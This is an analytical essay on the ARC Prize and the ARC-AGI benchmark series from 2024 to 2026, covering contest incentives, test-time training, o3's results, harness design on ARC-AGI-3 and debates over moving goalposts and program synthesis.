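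There is better evidence that the prize changed what some people worked on. ARC Prize knew of at least seven well-funded start-ups that had shifted their priorities to ARC-AGI by the end of 2024. The top score on the private puzzles rose from 20% in 2020 to 33% in 2023, then to 55.5% during the five-month 2024 contest. But one team, MindsAI, held both the 33% and 55.5% scores, and its members Jack Cole and Mohamed Osman had started using test-time training in 2023, before the prize existed. The prize later made their idea popular.

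### New ideas or more practice

At the launch, Patel asked Chollet what would count as cheating. Chollet said it would be cheating to generate millions of puzzles, hoping some would overlap with the test, and train a system to memorize them. He added that a model might need some ARC-like training to pick up core knowledge, but surely not tens of millions of tasks.

According to *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026), the highest-scoring systems of 2024 and 2025 trained on generated puzzles, and NVARC's main model trained on 3.26 million samples. That figure includes altered copies, so the number of distinct puzzles was smaller. Some of the generated puzzles only applied rules from the public training set to new grids, so training on them could not expose a system to new rules before the test.

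These systems did poorly without adapting to each puzzle, which suggests they had not simply memorized the answers. Chollet told Patel that Cole's model got only 1 or 2% without test-time training, and by the end of the 2024 contest no frozen model that predicted grids directly had scored above 11%, according to *ARC Prize 2024*. Chollet praised Cole's method for adapting to each puzzle and even called it a form of program synthesis, though it also relied on millions of generated puzzles. He thought the method recombined a vast number of learned pieces in simple ways, whereas ordinary program search combined a few pieces in complicated ways. He expected the best system to lie between the two.

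The winning systems did adapt, but only after a huge amount of practice. *ARC Prize 2024* also acknowledges that successful test-time training relied heavily on extra ARC-like data. Chollet's 2019 formula divides by experience, so by that standard a system that needs hundreds of thousands of practice puzzles is far less intelligent than a child who needs none, even if their scores are equal. The contest did not measure this difference, because it limited the computing power an entry could use during the test but not how much its makers trained it beforehand.

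The small networks are better candidates for new ideas. CompressARC trains only on the puzzle it is solving, so its results can't come from training on similar puzzles, although its lowest reported score is no better than what brute-force search achieved in 2020. The Tiny Recursive Model does train on other ARC puzzles. *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that networks of this kind usually also train on the example pairs of the test puzzles, with the final answers hidden, and learn a separate label for each puzzle. They can't attempt a new puzzle without more training. Still, they reach their scores without a large language model, which is the sort of alternative the founders wanted. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Mithil Vakde, who works independently in Bangalore, describes matching the Tiny Recursive Model's ARC-AGI-1 score with a small transformer that took an hour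 and a half to train. By December 2026, a 76-million-parameter network trained from scratch had reached 35.69% on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard, above NVARC's winning score of a year earlier, though on a different set of puzzles.

The contest paid for such work mainly through the paper awards. In 2025 the first prize for a paper was $50,000 and the first prize for a score was $25,000, so an entrant could earn more for a paper with an interesting idea than for the highest score.

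It is harder to tell whether Chen's system, which scored 91.25%, contains a new idea, because news reports of the win, including EconoTimes', do not explain how it works. A year before, Chollet and colleagues had judged that engineering was now the main obstacle to scoring 85% on this kind of puzzle, and that new ideas were needed mainly to solve such puzzles efficiently. If they were right, an entrant could win the Grand Prize without the breakthrough it was meant to reward. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*, a page of rules from before the 2026 contest, made first prize depend on "solution type" as well as open release, but did not define which types would qualify.

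### Publishing and building on it

MindsAI's 55.5% was the best score of the 2024 contest, but the team kept its code private and gave up the prize. First place was worth $25,000 that year, and a company might value an unpublished lead more highly. ARC Prize admitted that its incentives did not suit well-funded start-ups. In 2025 MindsAI submitted an open entry and took third place. For 2026 ARC Prize required entrants to publish their solutions before they received an official private score, so a team could no longer learn that it had the best system and then keep it secret.

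When teams did publish their work, others built on it, much as the founders had hoped. NVARC started from the ARChitects' published system and, according to ARC Prize (2025), added components based on the Tiny Recursive Model. In 2026 Case and Danger combined NVARC's published system with AlexNot, their program-search system, which uses no neural networks. AlexNot alone solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, using about 30 seconds of CPU time on each. The combination scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard. This supports Chollet's view that neural networks and program search have complementary strengths, although here the two ran side by side and the network did not guide the search.

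Although MindsAI kept its code secret, its results inspired other teams to invent their own versions of test-time training in 2024. Knowing that a method works can be enough for a capable team to reproduce it, so some of this progress might have happened without the publication rule.

The founders also have a research lab, Ndea, which Knoop mentions in ARC Prize's account of the 2025 results. The publication rule applies to people who compete for prizes, so it does not require Ndea to publish. But Chollet told Patel that "If there's no sharing, there's no progress", and that argument applies to his own lab as much as to OpenAI.

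### Beyond the puzzles

The founders wanted to change AI research in general, and a better puzzle solver helps with that only if its methods work elsewhere. In December 2024, ARC Prize described a "massive vibe shift" away from pure scaling, "in part catalyzed by ARC Prize", and gave two examples: AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's system for proving theorems, and OpenAI's o1. But DeepMind published AlphaProof in July, the month after the prize launched, and OpenAI released o1-preview in September. Projects of that size take more than a few months, so the prize is very unlikely to have prompted either.

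There is less evidence that methods from the contest have spread beyond it. The organisers predicted in 2024 that test-time training, or something derived from it, would become popular from 2026 onwards. At the end of 2025 ARC Prize reported that a harness, the software built around a model, could raise scores on ARC-AGI-2 considerably. One from the company Poetiq worked with both Gemini and Claude, but the harnesses ARC Prize had seen were still specific to one domain. Case and Danger, who built AlexNot, adapted it for a use outside ARC, recovering differential equations from noisy measurements. The benchmark spread faster than the methods, and by late 2025 OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI were reporting ARC-AGI scores for their models.

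The ARC-AGI-3 contest also suggests that the prize did more to draw people to ARC than to draw them away from LLMs. All three leading entries in mid-2026 used open-weight LLMs from the Qwen and Gemma families. According to ARC Prize, Tufa Labs, which was then in the lead, attributed its gains to better base models and to letting the model see images of the games, and found that hand-crafted tools made its results worse. Independent researchers had found a good way to use LLMs, but much of their progress came from the companies that trained the models. In the winning paper of 2026, Alexis Fox and colleagues similarly give a model a full record of what it has seen and done, and let it search the record with code. Many kinds of long task require such memory, so this may be one of the contest's more transferable ideas.

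### Whether to speed up AGI in the open

The 2026 rules list accelerating the discovery of AGI among the competition's goals. Anyone who thinks AGI could be dangerous, or that society needs more time to prepare for it, has a reason to hope the prize fails. Open release makes this worry more serious because nobody can take back a method once it is public.

The founders defend openness mostly on grounds of speed and fairness. Knoop told Patel that an open community innovates better than a few labs working in secret, and ARC Prize says that sharing helps ensure AGI benefits all of humanity. Neither point addresses the concern that faster progress is itself dangerous. ARC Prize came closer to addressing it in 2024, when it discussed SB-1047, a Californian bill on the existential risks of AI that the governor had vetoed. It argued that the bill rested on the belief that scaling would lead to AGI,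 and that the governor was right to think innovation was still needed. This is a reason not to worry yet, but it holds only until somebody finds the missing ideas, which the prize pays people to do.

Case and Danger defend open work for different reasons. They argue that symbolic systems like AlexNot would be safer because people can read and verify their reasoning, and that cheap systems on ordinary hardware would keep power from concentrating in a few companies. These arguments favor a particular kind of AI, but the contest rewards any published method that scores well, including large neural networks whose reasoning nobody can read.

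## How their account changed as reasoning models advanced

In June 2024, many people who expected scaling to lead to AGI agreed with Chollet that LLMs were missing something, but they thought adding it would be fairly straightforward. Patel put their view to Chollet in the launch interview, saying that a big enough LLM already had the knowledge it needed and that reinforcement learning could teach it to use that knowledge for slow, deliberate reasoning. (Reinforcement learning rewards a model for good results instead of giving it text to imitate.) Chollet disagreed about how easy the missing part would be to add, replying, "It is everything. It is the important part."

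Patel also asked what Chollet would conclude if the biggest LLM in a year's time scored 80% on ARC. Chollet was "pretty skeptical" that this would happen, and if it did, he would first want to rule out that the model had been trained on millions of similar puzzles. He would change his mind about LLMs if he saw "a critical mass of cases" in which a model adapted on the spot to something truly new to it. If an AI system could do that and pick up new skills efficiently, he would think it was on the path to AGI. He didn't say how many cases would make a critical mass, or how efficient the system would have to be.

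### o1 and o3

OpenAI released o1-preview three months later. The finished o1 scored between 20.5% and 35% on ARC-AGI-1, depending on how long it reasoned, compared with GPT-4o's 5%. On 20 December 2024 Chollet announced much higher scores for o3, in a statement that Willison (2024) reposted. Making six attempts at each puzzle, o3 solved 75.7% of the semi-private set within ARC Prize's $10,000 limit. It solved 87.5% with 1,024 attempts at each, which took 172 times as much computing. The larger run cost about $4,500 a puzzle, which would put the cheaper one at roughly $26.

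Chollet's forecast failed within about six months, though only at the expensive setting. o3 seems a fair test of his disagreement with Patel, even if it was no longer just an LLM, because it was an LLM with the addition Patel had described. Chollet's caveat about training doesn't apply, since OpenAI said it had trained o3 on 75% of the public training set, or about 300 puzzles, not millions. ARC Prize had not tested a version without this training, so nobody outside OpenAI knew how much it had helped.

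Chollet accepted that o3 had shown "novel task adaptation ability never seen before in the GPT-family models", which was the kind of evidence he had asked for. He could still have reservations without contradicting himself, because one benchmark was well short of a critical mass of cases and $4,500 a puzzle was far from efficient. He also pointed out that o3 failed some very easy puzzles, and said he did not think it was AGI.

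Chollet was right that the addition was important, because it took scores from 5% to over 75%. The people Patel described were right that it could come soon and that companies could build it on top of LLMs. These views were compatible, since something can be essential and also fairly easy to add, but Chollet seems to have inferred that an essential addition would not be easy. Outsiders can't readily judge how easy it was, because OpenAI did not publish its method.

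### Programs in plain language

Chollet had to guess how o3 worked. In ARC Prize's post on the results, he suggested that it wrote many possible chains of thought, each describing steps that might solve the puzzle, then judged which was best and followed it. He called this a search over programs written in natural language. For the puzzle with the blue shape, two such programs might be "colour the enclosed cells yellow" and "colour every background cell near the blue shape yellow".

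Chollet noted that o3, unlike the program search he had recommended, could not check its programs by running them on the examples. It had to rely on a model's judgement instead, which might fail on unfamiliar puzzles. He also thought that o3 depended on human-labelled examples of reasoning. A month later, DeepSeek showed with R1-Zero that reasoning models can be trained without them.

In the same post, ARC Prize promised a harder benchmark. On 8 January 2025 it announced a foundation that would be "a North Star for AGI". This changed the founders' plan from June 2024, when the benchmark had served mainly as a target for the contest. Making new benchmarks as AI improved was now a goal in itself.

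### ARC-AGI-2 and refinement loops

The harder benchmark, ARC-AGI-2, came out on 24 March 2025. It kept the coloured-grid format but put more weight on what The Decoder calls compositional generalization, the ability to combine familiar concepts in new ways. Chollet and colleagues had between two and ten members of the public attempt each puzzle, and kept only the puzzles that at least two of them solved. This shows that people can solve the puzzles without training, but it doesn't quite show that the puzzles are easy, since a puzzle that only two out of ten people solved would have been kept.

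Chollet had predicted that o3 would score below 30% on the new puzzles even with a lot of computing power, and the released version got 1 or 2%. But the benchmark stayed hard for less than a year. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025) reports that the company Poetiq reached 75% on the public puzzles in December 2025, using GPT-5.2 at under $8 a puzzle. On ARC-AGI-1, GPT-5.2 could match o3's best score for about $12 a puzzle, compared with $4,500 for o3.

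That month, Knoop revised the founders' account in ARC Prize's review of the year. He put reasoning systems on a par with the invention of LLMs, a marked change from calling LLMs an off-ramp. He attributed much of the year's progress to refinement loops, in which a system proposes a solution, checks it against feedback and improves it. He wrote that "refinement is intelligence" from the perspective of information theory. Chollet and colleagues describe refinement as optimising a program for each task, so the term covers both Greenblatt's debugging of Python code and a model that corrects itself as it reasons.

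Knoop granted that these systems had some fluid intelligence, but thought that how well they reasoned still depended on what they knew. He also suspected that developers' training data contained ARC puzzles. *ARC Prize 2025 refinement loops drive AI reasoning progress* (2025), a summary of his review, mentions one sign of this. Models receive the grids as numbers, yet some referred to the correct colour for each number without being told the code.

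In his review, Knoop argued, as the technical report had, that engineering could close the gap in accuracy but that closing the gap in efficiency would take new ideas. If efficiency means cost, the fall from $4,500 to $12 makes it doubtful that new ideas were needed. Most of the saving came from making fewer attempts in parallel. Better models could manage with fewer attempts, and it isn't obvious that this took the kind of new idea Knoop had in mind. Prices are a poor measure of efficiency in the sense used in Chollet's 2019 paper, which is how much experience a system needs in order to learn.

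### From below 1% to 100%

In March 2026 the organisers moved from puzzles to games with ARC-AGI-3. A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and a list of permitted actions, without being told the rules or the goal. The player has to explore, work out how the game behaves, decide what would count as winning and plan how to get there. The score compares the number of actions a system uses on each level with a human baseline. A system gets 100% if it completes every level at least as efficiently as the baseline, which most people don't manage. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

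Every frontier model scored below 1% when ARC-AGI-3 launched, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. In May, ARC Prize reviewed 160 attempts by two newer models in *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The models often recognised what a single action had done but misunderstood how the game worked. In some attempts they dropped a correct hypothesis, and in others they kept a wrong one.

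The scores below are for the semi-private games. The standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it saves. The provider adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves.

| Date (2026) | Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | best at launch | below 1% | – |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| August | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
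| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

ARC Prize published the December scores with its contest results. On OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra, Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation called the model "a meaningful step change", partly because of how efficiently it learned.

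Whether this closes Knoop's efficiency gap depends on whether efficiency is measured in actions or dollars. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median tester on nearly all levels, but its 99.9% run cost about $19,000. Even if the run included all 110 private games, it cost over $170 a game. By ARC Prize's figures, a tester spent about ten minutes on each game, which would cost about $5 a game at $30 an hour.

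### Which score counts

The table has two columns because OpenAI objected to the official test. GPT-5.6 Sol had solved longstanding open problems in mathematics, yet scored 7.8% on simple-looking games. OpenAI examined the harness and found that it discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. It also removed the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, which is room for at most 42 grids of 4,096 cells each. This is like learning a new board game while forgetting, after each move, everything you had thought about it except a brief note, and after 40 moves or so, starting to forget what happened at the beginning as well.

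OpenAI changed both settings so that the model kept its reasoning and summarised conversations that became too long, a process called compaction. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as much text. OpenAI already used both settings in its own products, so it had not devised them for ARC.

ARC Prize had chosen a plain harness to compare models on equal terms and expose their weaknesses. It also worried that developers would tailor a harness to the benchmark. A commenter in *From 0% to 36% on Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3*, a discussion from launch week, replied that the hidden games would penalise such a harness anyway. That seems right for a harness that suits only the public games, but less convincing for one that builds in a good method for playing this whole type of game, because people would then have supplied part of the intelligence the test is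 meant to measure.

From September, ARC Prize published both kinds of score. GPT-6 Astra's results suggest that memory was the main obstacle. With the standard harness, raising the model's reasoning effort from medium to maximum increased its score from 38.6% to 62.7%. With the adapter, it scored 98.4% at medium effort, which left little room for improvement. The adapter score is therefore the better measure of what the model can do. The standard score is more useful for comparing companies, but it also depends on how well each company's model performs after losing its reasoning. Claude Fable 5.2 beat GPT-6.2 Astra on the standard harness, and its lead might shrink or disappear if both models kept their reasoning.

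Other developers did much more than restore a model's memory. Jeremy Berman, who had earlier built one of the best systems for ARC-AGI-1, gave models a computer where they could write code and keep files. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) introduced Schema, a harness that has a model write each game's rules as a program. Both tested GPT-5.6 Sol on the 25 public games.

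| Set-up | GPT-5.6 Sol's score |
|---|---|
| Official harness | 13.3% |
| Retained reasoning and compaction | 38.3% |
| Berman's computer | 73.7% |
| Schema | 95.35% |

The public games are easier than the private ones, and developers can study them while they build. Zeng and colleagues also used more reasoning to rerun any game that scored below 80 and kept the better result, which raises the average. But the differences are too big for these factors to explain fully. In early 2026, someone who looked only at the official scores would have badly underestimated what existing models could do.

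### Moving the goalposts

When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that a near-perfect score would not prove that a system was AGI. In September it declined to claim that GPT-6 Astra was AGI, explaining that the benchmark's games are predictable and have fixed goals, so they leave out much of the real world's complexity. In December it announced ARC-AGI-4, planned for early 2027, which would address an "invention gap" between applying known ideas and creating new ones.

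In the online forum thread *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) News and Discussions* (2026), one critic predicted in March that Chollet would dismiss success on ARC-AGI-3 as gaming the test, release ARC-AGI-4, and perhaps repeat this cycle for 25 years. After GPT-6 Astra's result, a commenter called intenex argued that a system is effectively AGI if it passes the best-known test of progress towards AGI after the test's makers have repeatedly made it harder.

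The founders answer that their method works by replacing beaten benchmarks. They look for something people can do and AI can't, wait for AI to catch up, and look again. The dates mostly support them. They promised ARC-AGI-2 in the same post that reported o3's success, and Alberto noted in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that ARC-AGI-4 was in preparation in July 2026, when the best official score on ARC-AGI-3 was still 7.8%. The forum's prediction was half right. A new benchmark followed, but ARC Prize called GPT-6 Astra's result meaningful progress towards generalization and did not accuse OpenAI of gaming the test.

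The founders have used the tests unevenly. In 2024 they treated low scores on ARC-AGI as strong evidence that LLMs lacked intelligence, but they later counted high scores only as progress. This is consistent, because an ability can be necessary for intelligence without being sufficient. But it means that no single benchmark in the series could have shown that the founders were wrong about AGI. How long each benchmark lasts is better evidence. ARC-AGI-1 lasted five years, ARC-AGI-2 about one, and ARC-AGI-3 just over five months. Tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI are getting much harder to find, and Chollet wrote in December 2024 that AGI arrives when nobody can make them.

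ARC-AGI-4 may be a bigger change than earlier versions were, because it isn't clear that inventing something new is easy for people. ARC Prize acknowledged in its announcement that AI could now work through open problems once someone had formalised them, and cited the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Very few people have had an idea as original as that proof must have required. ARC-AGI-4 continues the series if the invention gap means smaller things that almost anyone can do, such as making up a good game. But if it means founding a new branch of mathematics, most humans would fail too, and the test would no longer compare AI with ordinary human intelligence.

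### What counts as a program

A second criticism concerns the founders' claim that AI needs program synthesis, their preferred alternative to scaling. The claim excludes almost nothing if a chain of thought counts as a program. By that definition, o3 was doing program synthesis and its success supports the founders. But any system that solves an unfamiliar problem goes through some series of steps, and one can always call those steps a program.

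In the narrow sense, program synthesis means producing explicit programs that a computer can run and check. The claim that this is necessary can be tested, and it failed if Chollet is right that o3 passed 85% on ARC-AGI-1 by reasoning in words. Searching for programs without a neural network hasn't done especially well either. Case and Danger's AlexNot solved far fewer of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles than Poetiq did with GPT-5.2. However, AlexNot cost $0.000035 a puzzle, compared with Poetiq's limit of $8, and it lacks the neural network that Chollet had always wanted to guide the search.

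Schema is much closer to what he wanted. Suppose the player presses "right" in a game and a block moves one cell. The model writes a program in which "right" always moves the block one cell. When the block later reaches a wall and stays where it is, the program's prediction is wrong, so the model adds a rule about walls and checks the new version against everything that has happened so far. It can then try out long plans inside the program without using up actions in the real game.

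Berman's experiment shows that a model may do something similar without instructions. 凤凰网科技's *Opus 5通关ARC-AGI-3！Harness正在变成捆住模型的绳子* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that Claude Opus 5 scored 96.2% on the public games with Berman's computer, for $540 in total. The model wrote 269 programs, though Berman's prompt did not ask for any. It wrote code to interpret the grid in all 25 games and code to search for plans in 23. It built a working simulator in only nine, so it could evidently play most of the games well without one.

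GPT-6 Astra falls between the two senses. ARC Prize's harness gave it no tools for running code, but it wrote notes that expressed the games' mechanics as logical rules, in a compact shorthand it invented to track the game and plan its moves. These notes are much more like a program than ordinary English reasoning is, though only the model itself could carry them out.

This suggests a testable version of the founders' thesis that has not yet been refuted: systems that handle new tasks well do so by forming explicit rules for each task and reusing them. One could test it by stopping a model from writing such rules and seeing whether its score falls. Current evidence can't settle it, because a model might write rules that contribute little to its play, and harnesses tend to change several things at once. Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and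 Verification*, acknowledges that an earlier agent combined programs that modeled the game with regular simplification and exact checks against past moves, which left it unclear what had produced the score. Even if the thesis is right, it gives researchers little reason to turn away from LLMs, because an LLM wrote the rules in Schema, Berman's experiment and GPT-6 Astra.
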